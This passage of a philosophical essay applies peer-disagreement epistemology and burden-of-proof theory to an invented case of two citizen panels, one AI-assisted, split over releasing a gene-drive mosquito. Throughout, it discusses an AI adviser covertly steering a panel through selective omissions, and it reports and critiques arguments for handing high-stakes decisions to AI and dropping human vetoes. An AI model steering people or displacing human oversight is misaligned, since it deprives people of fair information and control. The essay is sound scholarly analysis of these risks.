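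Independence doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. Christensen thinks the first person could keep her answer if her friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. She has checked her answer against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently hasn't. She can use this fact about how they reached their answers without assuming that hers is correct.

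### Whether the original evidence still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports 20% confidence in some claim. One person judges it correctly and is 20% confident, while the other misjudges it and is 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, whatever the evidence supports.

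Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, on which the right level of confidence depends on both the original evidence and what peers believe. In this example, it would be between 20% and 50%. He thinks even someone who is right should take other people's disagreement into account. For example, a mathematician who has found a sound proof should become less confident if one colleague after another independently examines and rejects it.

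Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to the other person's opinion but doesn't excuse the original mistake, so the person who started at 80% is still unreasonable at 50%. This is a good answer to the charge that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence, but it does little to help that person discover the mistake. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) discusses another awkward consequence of the view. Some of its supporters' peers reject it, so the supporters should apparently become less confident in it too.

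### Applying this to the panels

The mosquito panels aren't peers at first, because one has heard things from the adviser that the other hasn't. If they exchange all their material, members should then ask which panel they would have thought, before either met, was more likely to be right if the two disagreed. The government drew both panels by lot from the same population, which is a good independent reason to consider them equals in everything except the adviser.

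Elga allows for such differences in circumstances. If someone knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and they disagree on a hot day, she can reasonably favour her own answer. Having the adviser is a similar circumstance, except that the panels don't know whether it improved or worsened the assisted members' thinking.

Members also need to consider the disagreement they had already seen within their own panel. A supporter of release in the assisted panel knew that 8 of her 19 colleagues opposed it. Adding the other panel's votes turns her side's 12 to 8 majority into a 20 to 20 tie. She has lost her majority, but 8 members of the other panel agree with her. Since a four-vote gap is ordinary between identical panels, the result is weak evidence about whether one panel reasons better.

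### Can the assisted panel vouch for itself?

The possibility of steering gives the assisted panel another reason for doubt. Philosophers call information that removes a belief's justification a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the grounds for the belief don't support it as they seemed to.

Christensen describes a museum visitor who sees what looks like a red canvas. The visitor then reads on a notice that the artist painted half the canvases red and half white, and lit the white ones to look red. The visitor can no longer rely on how the canvas looks and should be about 50% confident that it is red, even though the notice isn't evidence that this canvas is white.

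The argument against the assisted panel has five premises:

1. There is a substantial chance that the adviser steered the members.
2. If it did, its arguments would seem about as convincing to them as if it had informed them fairly.
3. So finding the arguments convincing doesn't tell the members which of these happened.
4. They can't establish that the adviser was fair by pointing out that it led them to the right conclusion, because that conclusion is what the steering would have produced.
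5. They have no other good evidence that it was fair.

If all five are true, the members should become less confident. Suppose they would be 80% confident that release is right if they knew the adviser had been fair, and 50% confident if they knew it would have argued for release whatever the evidence. If they think these two cases are equally likely, they should be 65% confident. Their evidence for release is weaker, but this gives them no reason to think the unassisted panel is right.

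The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to the claim about how steering feels, because people's sense of having learned a lot did not indicate accuracy.

The claim that there is a substantial chance of steering is easier to attack. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, compares a friend who remarks that you might be a brain in a vat with one who says she flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one. Only the second gives you new evidence that something is wrong. Similarly, the mere possibility that an AI steered you gives you little reason to doubt your conclusion. You have a strong reason if you learn that this adviser has moved other panels toward release regardless of the evidence.

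The last premise may also be false, or become false later. An omission audit or a trial with an opposite adviser could provide evidence of fairness that doesn't depend on the panel's judgment. Members can also check some of the adviser's claims with an ecologist.

A defender of the panel might argue, following Kelly, that members who recognise a good argument have more than a feeling of conviction. This is fair when they can see the whole argument, as with a proof. It helps less when the adviser discloses arguments selectively, because each one it mentioned can be good while the ones it left out are better.

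The defeater also applies to the people the adviser may have steered, not to the arguments. Christensen imagines taking a pill that has a 50% chance of impairing his algebra without his noticing. He should doubt his answer, but his pill gives someone else who works through the problem no reason to doubt theirs. In the same way, an evidence-only panel can judge the adviser's arguments without worrying that it has deferred to the adviser, though it still has to worry about what the adviser left out.

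### Upbringing, culture and evolution

A member of the assisted panel could reply that nobody's moral views come from reasoning alone. An unassisted member who dislikes altering a wild species may feel that way because of the family, country or religion she grew up in. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining it through causes unrelated to whether it is true.

Vavova discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

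According to Vavova, White (2010) argues in *You just believe that because* that such discoveries matter only because they reveal something else, such as disagreement. Vavova objects that if a dictator brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but they would still have reason to worry once they found out. Similarly, a prejudice that both mosquito panels share would not show up as a difference between them.

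Her own rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. In her main example, people read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they subliminally primed half the participants to read the data that way. Each participant now has about a 50% chance of having misread the data, and can't dismiss this by saying that pet therapy does work. Silva (2018) argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that learning that a belief is due to upbringing can by itself make the belief less justified.

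Evolution threatens moral beliefs more generally. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped our basic values according to what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to them. Street concludes that we should reject independent moral truths but keep making moral judgments.

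This argument doesn't support one panel over the other. Evolution presumably favoured people who cared about children, so the argument could debunk the assisted panel's concern about malaria deaths as easily as the other panel's caution. It is also hard to act on, because to work out how far evolution misled us about morality, we would have to compare our moral beliefs with others that have the same origin.

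### Are the two defeaters equally strong?

Under Independence, neither panel can call the other biased on the evidence of its vote alone, because that would assume the vote was wrong. Members of the unassisted panel may suspect that a chatbot manipulated the assisted panel, and members of the assisted panel may suspect that prejudice held back the unassisted one, but either suspicion needs other evidence. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) examines how often people can rationally keep a belief by dismissing those who disagree as biased.

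Upbringing and evolution affected members of both panels, so they are reasons for all 40 people to be less confident, but they are poor explanations of why the panels differ. The adviser is an additional reason for doubt only for the assisted panel. That panel isn't necessarily less reliable overall, because an adviser can also correct older biases, for example by presenting a moral tradition that no member grew up with.

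Twenty people have somewhat different upbringings, so some of their biases may cancel out, and they can challenge one another's assumptions. If all 20 consult the same adviser, any bias in its answers pushes them all the same way. But some biases are common to a whole culture, and people who share a bias won't expose it by talking to one another.

The steering defeater is therefore stronger when there is specific evidence against this adviser, such as an audit showing that its omissions mostly favor one side. Without such evidence, it is only moderately stronger than the doubts that apply to everyone. It is also much easier to investigate than those doubts, because the government can replace the adviser but can't change how members were raised.

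Members can keep their conclusion and still act on the worry. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify abandoning it, and argues that learning this can still give people a practical reason to respond. A member could continue to support release and also ask for the omission audit.

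### How much the number of believers matters

Suppose the government runs much larger panels, and 200 assisted members mostly favour release. It is natural to think that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, says when this is true. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and an odd number *n* of people vote on it. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and once we fix the correct answer, their votes are independent. Then:

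probability that the majority is right = sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If *p* is above 0.5, the probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 0.6, it is 65% for 3 people, 83% for 21 and 98% for 101. If *p* is below 0.5, the probability falls toward 0, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

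Elga uses this reasoning to answer the complaint that the equal weight view leaves people with too little trust in themselves. If 99 peers have independently reached a different answer, he thinks they should outweigh your judgment. Kelly agrees that independent opinions can add up, but warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". If students believe something only because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

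When members share an adviser, their errors may be correlated. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, 200 members carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, which is 200 divided by the design effect (1 + 199 × 0.3). Twenty members would already carry as much as 3.0 independent ones, so the other 180 add very little.

A majority vote can do even worse than this suggests. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, and each member copies it with probability 55% and otherwise judges independently, also with 60% accuracy. The correlation is again about 0.3. When the adviser is wrong, only about 27% of members are right, so the majority is almost certainly wrong too. The majority of 200 people is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as the adviser alone. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the majority would be too, so sharing a very good adviser can still be worth the loss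 of independence.

Unassisted members aren't independent either, because they share briefing papers, witnesses, a facilitator and much of the same news. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 of them would be worth about 9.6 independent people, which is still more than 3.3. People can also vote alike because they all recognised good evidence. The harmful correlation is between their mistakes, and nobody can calculate that from the votes without knowing the right answer.

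### When the disagreement is moral

Peers are harder to identify in ethics than in arithmetic. Friends who split a bill can use a calculator to check how often each has been right, but nobody has a comparable record of who was right about ethics.

Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. He thinks if Ann sets all of this aside, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to suspend judgment. Christensen isn't sure, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He suggests the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as the disagreement widens.

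The mosquito panels probably have much more common ground than Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics. Both panels are cross-sections of the same population, and most members presumably agree that children's deaths are terrible and that wild species matter to some extent. So the panels have less excuse than Ann and Beth for ignoring each other.

Another possibility is that both panels are reasonable. Kelly points out that the equal weight view seems to require the uniqueness thesis, that a given body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. If the same evidence can support several levels, two people may disagree without either having made a mistake.

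Christensen doubts that this settles much in practice. He imagines two doctors with the same evidence about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, while the other is 65% confident in a rival theory that calls for a different one. He argues that the first doctor would be wrong to admit that her colleague's view is equally well supported and then prescribe the excruciating treatment because she happens to hold her own view. A similar objection applies to a panel that recommends an irreversible release while admitting that the opposing view is equally well supported.

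But the doctors disagree about a fact, and the patient's illness has one cause. If the panels agree on the facts and differ only in how much they value a wild species, it is less clear that either can be mistaken. A moral realist would still treat the disagreement as a sign of possible error. Someone who thinks there is no independent moral truth might treat it as a conflict to negotiate, although panel members could still be wrong about what they care about.

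Some philosophers also think people shouldn't adopt a moral belief just because someone else says it's true. There is nothing odd about asking a stranger when the next train leaves, but it is odder to ask whether you may lie to your father and accept the answer without knowing why it is right. One explanation, from Alison Hills, is that deferring to someone doesn't provide understanding. Critics reply that deference is sometimes wise, for example when someone who knows that anger is distorting her judgment trusts a calmer friend.

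If testimony alone isn't enough for a moral belief, an assisted member who adopted the adviser's recommendation without grasping any reason for it has a defective belief, even if releasing the gene drive is right. An unassisted member would make the same mistake if she switched sides just because the other panel disagreed. Either member can rely on the adviser or the other panel for facts, such as how far the gene drive would spread, and can become less confident because others disagree. But to reach a new moral conclusion, she needs a reason she understands. If an assisted member tells an unassisted one that a child's death is as irreversible as the loss of a species, she can weigh that for herself, whether a person or an AI system thought of it first.

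## Which side should have to explain the difference

Members of both mosquito panels now have reasons to be less sure of themselves, but the government still has to decide what to do while it waits for test results. People who distrust the adviser will say the assisted panel should explain its extra 20 points before anyone acts on them, while people who trust it will say the unassisted panel should explain why it fell short. They disagree about which panel has the burden of explanation, meaning that it must account for the difference and the other panel's conclusion stands until it does. If the assisted panel has the burden and can't meet it, the unassisted panel's majority prevails and the government releases nothing, whereas the release goes ahead if the unassisted panel has the burden and can't meet it.

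### Burdens of proof in law

Lawyers have worked out the idea of a burden in the most detail. According to *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), a party with a burden of proof fails to establish its claim unless it provides the kind of argument or evidence that the burden requires. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, distinguish three burdens by asking who would lose in different circumstances:

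- The burden of production falls on whoever would lose the point if nobody offered any evidence on it.
- The burden of persuasion falls on whoever would lose the point at the end if the evidence were balanced.
- The tactical burden falls on whoever would probably lose the point if the case stopped now.

Legal rules fix which side has the burdens of production and persuasion, but the tactical burden can shift between the sides with each new piece of evidence.

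Each burden also has a standard, which is how strong the evidence must be. The standard for the burden of production is low, sometimes just a "scintilla" of evidence. To meet the burden of persuasion, a claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that the claim is more probable than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A presumption, such as a defendant's innocence, is what the court accepts until someone offers enough evidence against it.

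The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different people. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, give the example of a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. He has to produce some evidence for it, because the prosecution can't anticipate every excuse. Once he does, the prosecution must persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. In a contract dispute, a defendant who claims that she was insane when she accepted an offer has both burdens, and she loses if the evidence on her sanity is balanced.

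A side that fails to meet its burden of persuasion hasn't been proven wrong. A jury that acquits may still think the defendant is probably guilty. Likewise, if the assisted panel can't explain its 60%, the government may have reason not to act on that figure, but that doesn't show the unassisted panel was right.

Some scholars doubt that these rules work outside a courtroom. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes Gaskins's complaint that burdens encourage people to argue "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". It also gives Allen's reply that a court has to decide under uncertainty, so it needs a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. The government is in the same position. But Allen adds that everyone in a trial knows the standards in advance. If the government chooses who has the burden after counting the votes, people will reasonably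 suspect that it made the choice to get the answer it wanted.

### Four reasons for placing it

People usually give one of four reasons for putting a burden on someone. The table shows where each reason leads in the invented case.

| Reason | Usual rule | Who has the burden in the mosquito case |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Whoever has the records should produce them | The adviser's developer |
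| Which error is worse | Whoever risks the worse error has to meet a higher standard | Supporters of release, if a bad release would do more harm than going without a good one |
| What is usually true | Whoever claims an exception has to show it | Whichever kind of panel is wrong more often, which nobody has measured |
| Who wants change | Whoever proposes an action has to justify it | Supporters of release, in both panels |

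*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* illustrates the last reason with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants an investor to put money into his property, and a second person opposes it. The investor will pay only if he is convinced that the property is profitable. If he stays in doubt, the second person wins, so the first bears what Wigmore calls the risk of non-persuasion. The second person still takes some risk by saying nothing, because even a weak argument might convince the investor.

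If the votes were reversed, with 60% of the unassisted panel and 40% of the assisted panel approving, the developer would still hold the records. But the majority of the unassisted panel would now be the people who want change and risk an irreversible mistake. Caution about gene drives would then put the burden on the unassisted panel, so someone who would put it on the assisted panel in both cases must be relying on distrust of the adviser.

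### Making the assisted side explain

The best-developed reasons for distrusting the adviser come from Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy. His post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI doing philosophy with AI drawing hands. Image generators at the time drew good landscapes but often gave people six fingers. Anyone could see that the hands were wrong, and developers could collect more photographs of hands to train on. In philosophy, good training material is scarce and hard to produce, and people have no agreed account of what makes the reasoning good, so they can't easily tell whether a model is improving. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, which fits his argument because people could easily check the hands.

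Applied to the two panels, the case for putting the burden on the assisted side has three premises:

1. An adviser can steer a panel without the members noticing.
2. People often can't recognise a bad moral argument even when they can read all of it.
3. AI systems may become good at producing convincing moral arguments before they become good at producing correct ones.

If all three premises are true, an assisted panel's mistakes are harder to catch than an unassisted panel's. The persuasion experiments support the first premise, and centuries of disagreement among philosophers support the second. The third is a prediction. Dai makes it because AI training needs either a lot of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. He thinks AI could even slow progress in philosophy by convincing people of ideas that only sound plausible.

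How far a panel should trust an adviser's moral arguments depends on how often the adviser makes errors as well as how hard those errors are to spot. Suppose a quarter of the panelists' arguments are bad, and so are a quarter of the adviser's. The panel accepts every good argument. It catches 80% of the panelists' bad arguments but only 40% of the adviser's, because they are better written. About 6% of the arguments it accepts from panelists are then bad, compared with 17% of those it accepts from the adviser. But if only 5% of the adviser's arguments were bad to begin with, just 3% of those accepted would be bad, and the panel would do better to rely on the adviser.

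A commenter on Dai's post raised a different objection, that judging philosophy might be no harder than judging economic policy, where a proposal can also look good and be bad. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. The chance of recovery matters in the mosquito case because the government may not be able to recall a gene drive that has spread through a wild population.

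Dai's argument gives little support to the unassisted panel's result, though. He thinks humans are terrible at philosophy too, and he favours pausing AI development to work on the problem. Bad moral reasoning is hard to recognise whether it comes from a model or another person. His worries are therefore a better reason for the government to delay an irreversible decision than to accept the unassisted panel's 40% as correct.

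The burden could also be impossible to meet. Nobody can rule out every way an adviser might have steered a panel, just as no prosecutor can rule out every excuse in advance.

### Making the unassisted side explain

The opposing view is that people without the adviser know less and make more mistakes, so they should have to show what the assisted panel got wrong. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by Matthew Adelstein under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends the much stronger claim that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions.

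He gives three reasons to expect AI systems to decide better than people. Developers can aim to give them virtues, whereas evolution had no moral purpose. They could also become far more intelligent than people, and work fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He adds that nearly every past society committed terrible moral wrongs, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them.

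Bentham's Bulldog thinks a human veto over a wiser AI system would make its decisions worse, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a rank amateur could veto his moves. A second argument is that people have already made the moral changes they found easy to accept, so the errors an AI system could still correct will mostly be ones that people don't want to correct. We should then expect people to object strongly to the system's advice if it is right.

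The chess analogy assumes the point in dispute. We know that Carlsen is better than an amateur because he wins, and moral judgment has no equivalent of winning. The argument about remaining errors shows that people can resist correct advice, but they would also object if the adviser had made a mistake or steered them somewhere they didn't want to go. If people resist 80% of correct radical advice and 80% of incorrect radical advice, the government learns nothing from their resistance and has to judge the advice some other way.

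Even on his view, we shouldn't presume that the mosquito adviser is right. He would hand over most critical decisions to AI systems only if there were strong evidence that they weren't secretly pursuing other goals. They would also have to be good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise stable in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions, and already successful with lower-stakes ones. He also wants an intermediate period in which humans make the high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. The assisted panel resembles that period more than a handover.

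The premise that the unassisted panel knew less also needs checking. The trials of political learning, which used older chatbots, give little reason to assume it. If a test showed that the panel's members had missed something important about gene drives, they would have a specific mistake to explain.

Another objection is that a decision can be good and still exclude people who had a right to take part. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to better decisions. But voters can remove a representative. In the mosquito case, members of the assisted panel still cast the votes, so a presumption in their favour would not disenfranchise anyone unless the members were merely repeating the adviser.

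William MacAskill's position is more moderate. In the discussion below his essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he supports slowing AI development, particularly around human level. He also wants people to direct AI at hard problems of this kind and the most important decision-makers to listen to the results. Dai replied by asking what should happen if leaders can't or shouldn't trust those results. Another commenter then listed several positions and asked MacAskill which he held. One, which went well beyond what MacAskill had written, was that humanity should hand questions about the long-term future entirely to AI, because the people who would otherwise decide reason far worse than the best philosophers.

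### Favouring neither side

Perhaps neither panel should be presumed right, since under the principle of independence neither can call the other unreliable just because it voted differently. On this view, anyone who treats the unassisted panel as the norm and the assisted panel as the deviation needs to justify doing so.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs just because it is current. When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we ask whether they think decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and should explain why.

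Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level happened to be ideal. They accept that there can be good explanations for opposing both changes. Evolution may have set a quantity at a useful level, the change itself may be costly or risky, or people may have ties to the present arrangement that are worth respecting.

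In the panels' case, the quantity is the amount of help that members get. Someone who thinks an AI adviser would make members' judgment worse can consider whether taking away the expert witnesses or the briefing papers would improve it. Few people would say yes, and the rest need to explain why the traditional amount of help is ideal. They could reasonably answer that an adviser differs in kind from a witness, because members question it in private, no opposing adviser corrects it, and many panels may share its mistakes. This answer passes the test, but it also shows how to fix the problem, for instance by having two advisers with opposite leanings question each other in front of the panel.

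The test applies to the mosquitoes as well. An opponent who thinks having fewer of them would be bad can ask whether having more would be good. If not, she should explain why the present number is best. She might say that other species depend on it, or that nobody can undo a release. Both are good answers if the facts support them, but saying only that the mosquitoes have always been there would be less convincing.

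Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which can separate dislike of a change from dislike of its result. Suppose a new dam is about to double the number of mosquitoes, and the government releases a gene drive that keeps the number where it is. Years later it removes the dam, and the number starts to fall by half. If the opponent wouldn't breed extra mosquitoes to prevent this, she doesn't object to having fewer of them, so her objection must be to the risks of the release, which experts can study.

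A government that favours neither panel still needs a rule about when to act. While it waits for one side to persuade the other, it doesn't release the mosquitoes, so the unassisted majority gets the outcome it wanted.

### Putting the burden on an irreversible action

One such rule puts the burden of explanation on whoever wants to take an irreversible action, whether or not their panel used AI. The weight of that burden should depend on what is at stake.

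Let *p* be the probability that the assisted panel's conclusion is right. Let *G* be how much better things would be if the government acted on it and it was right, compared with not acting, and let *L* be how much worse they would be if it was wrong. On average, acting produces a benefit of:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when:

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

| Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Probability needed to act |
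|---|---|
| One-third as large | 0.25 |
| Equal | 0.5 |
| Three times as large | 0.75 |
| Nine times as large | 0.9 |

When the stakes are equal, the threshold is the same as the standard in an ordinary civil case. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

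The 60% approval in the assisted panel is the share of members who support release, not the value of *p*, because those members might all be right or all be wrong. The government has to estimate *p* from the tests of information, steering and noise, and from whatever ecologists can tell it.

Separating the threshold from the probability also prevents the common mistake of counting the same doubt twice. Suppose an official lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.65 because the adviser may have steered the panel, and then raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 for the same reason. The release now fails, though it would have passed with either change alone. Doubts about the adviser should affect only *p*, because the threshold should depend only on the consequences.

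The rule is seriously limited because the panels may disagree about *G* and *L* themselves. Suppose everyone accepts that *p* is 0.7. Members who consider a mistaken release nine times as bad as a successful one is good need *p* to be 0.9, so they vote no. Members who weigh the two equally need only 0.5, so they vote yes. The formula shows where they disagree but doesn't determine whose weights are right. The rule is also hard to apply if both panels reflected well and no answer is uniquely right.

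Supporters of release can also object that doing nothing is irreversible for the children who die. They are right, and this is a reason to include those deaths in *G*. Irreversibility matters separately because it affects what the government can do with later information.

### The value of waiting

If the government postpones the release, it can still go ahead later, but it may not be able to undo a release. Suppose *G* and *L* are both 100 and *p* is 0.6. Releasing the mosquitoes now is worth 20 on average (60 − 40). Suppose also that a one-year trial would show for certain whether release is right, but the delay would reduce the gain from 100 to 95. The government would then release the mosquitoes only if the trial showed that release was right, so waiting is worth 57 on average (0.6 × 95). Waiting is much better, even though *p* is above the threshold of 0.5.

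More generally, let *D* be the part of the gain that the delay would lose. Waiting for a conclusive trial is better than acting now whenever:

*p* < *L*/(*D* + *L*)

In the example this is 100/105, or about 0.95, so the government should act immediately only if it is at least 95% confident. If the delay would lose the whole gain, *D* equals *G* and the formula is the same as the original threshold.

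Real trials are less conclusive. Suppose this one gives the correct answer 80% of the time. The government would release the mosquitoes after a favourable result, and waiting would be worth about 38 on average, still more than the 20 from acting now. If the loss from delay were 50 points, perhaps because a severe malaria season is coming, waiting would be worth only 16, and the government should act now. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much officials can learn from the trial and how many people would die in the meantime. It is weak if officials keep postponing a decision without collecting any evidence.

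A smaller or reversible step can reduce the burden further. If the government could try the release on an isolated island, with the same possible gain but a loss of only 10 points if it went wrong, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. A trial would usually have a smaller gain as well, which would raise the threshold again, but what the government learned would still be valuable for the full release.

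Bentham's Bulldog disputes that irreversibility is a special reason against giving decisions to AI. Leaving power with people can be irreversible too, since they have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He asks why it should be riskier to start with AI in control and perhaps return control to humans than to start with humans in control and perhaps hand it to AI later. One answer is that whoever holds power can refuse to give it up, and we know more about how human governments refuse. He accepts that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

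### Putting the burden on the developer

The company that built the adviser may be the only party that can explain what the adviser did. It has the model's instructions and training records, and it may keep the panelists' conversations. Courts sometimes expect a party to prove facts that only that party can know. The same approach makes sense here because the developer can produce its records far more easily than the government can reconstruct them. Such records can be useful, as when researchers traced a slant in Grok's explanations to one guideline in its instructions.

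However, the developer may not know why its model leans one way. Its records could show that it never told the model to favour release, but training can produce a leaning that nobody intended. The panelists may also have confided in the adviser, so the developer would need their consent to publish what they wrote.

There also has to be a penalty for failing to explain the difference, or the burden has no force. The developer has no vote in the decision about the mosquitoes, but the government could make disclosure a condition of the contract and give the assisted panel's conclusion less weight if the developer refused. That penalty would fall partly on the panelists, who did nothing wrong, so the government should agree with the developer on access to the records before the panel meets.

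The developer is therefore well placed to bear the burden of production, since it can supply evidence about the adviser, but not the burden of persuasion, since it has no special authority on whether a government should release the mosquitoes.

### What would meet the burden

The rule for self-defence suggests a sensible way to divide the burden of proof. Critics of the assisted panel should first produce some specific evidence of steering, since any adviser could steer a panel. This is fair only if they can see the developer's records. If they produce such evidence, supporters of release should have to show that the conclusion holds up without the suspected influence. Likewise, anyone who says that the unassisted panel drifted with its majority should have to identify a missing argument or an early show of hands before that panel has to answer.

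The tactical burden would then shift as evidence came in. Suppose the omission audit finds that the adviser mostly left out points against release. Supporters then have to respond, so they run evidence-only panels with the completed pack and find that about 60% still approve. Opponents would then need something new, such as evidence that the completed pack was itself one-sided.

If a mistake would be as bad as a success would be good, the supporters need to show that release is more likely than not to be right. If a mistake would be nine times as bad, the required probability rises to 0.9, and the same results might leave them well short of it. They would then have failed to justify a full release, even though they had fully explained why the two panels disagree.

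### Arguments that nobody on the panel can follow

All of this assumes that people can understand the reasons once they have them. Suppose instead that a future adviser recommends release based on an argument with thousands of steps that no panelist or human expert can follow. The argument could be correct, or it could contain an error that nobody can find.

Dai explains how this could happen even with an adviser that faithfully does what people want. Every argument has objections and every objection has replies, so the number of branches grows exponentially. An AI system could map far more of them than anyone could read, but somebody still has to judge which deserve attention, and philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. Dai expects many people to be tempted to let the AI system draw the conclusion for them.

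A long mathematical proof raises a similar problem, but a computer can check each step against fixed rules. A computer could also check part of a moral argument if someone wrote the argument out formally, leaving the panel to judge only the premises. This would be progress, but much of the difficulty would remain, because people disagree about moral premises and about whether a formal version captures what they mean. Checking steps informally is less reliable than it seems. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 61%, although the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

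In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog discusses ways to trust a conclusion without following the argument for it. He attributes the most promising one to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly intelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts and scientific problems, and then put moral questions to the systems that did best.

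This would give an adviser the kind of track record that moral experts lack. But methods that work for checkable questions may not work for moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that a system could reason superbly and still reach the wrong moral view if it started from the wrong intuitions. A system's success at forecasting how far a gene drive will spread would be good reason to trust its next ecological forecast, but much weaker reason to trust its judgment about the value of a species.

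People can often recognise philosophy that is better than anything they could write, so another proposal is for philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and select ones slightly better than themselves. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. Errors could build up over the generations. If each generation had a 90% chance of choosing a better successor, and one failure spoiled everything after it, the chance of ten generations in a row succeeding would be only about 35%.

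Agreement between systems built in different ways would be further evidence, provided they didn't share the same training data and mistakes. That condition is hard to meet, since models from different companies already tend to shift people's writing in similar directions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even someone who agrees with him would need separate evidence that a particular adviser was such a system.

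A panel can still use an argument that it can't follow. If the adviser has a good record, its recommendation is a reason to investigate, run a small trial or look for a simpler argument that people can judge. It could also be enough to justify a decision that the government can easily reverse. For a permanent change with a large possible loss, the probability needed may be 0.9 or more, and none of these indirect checks has yet been shown to provide that much confidence about a moral question. If the argument is right, however, people will die while the government looks for a version it can understand. The government should therefore estimate the harm from each year of delay and keep comparing it with what it expects to learn.
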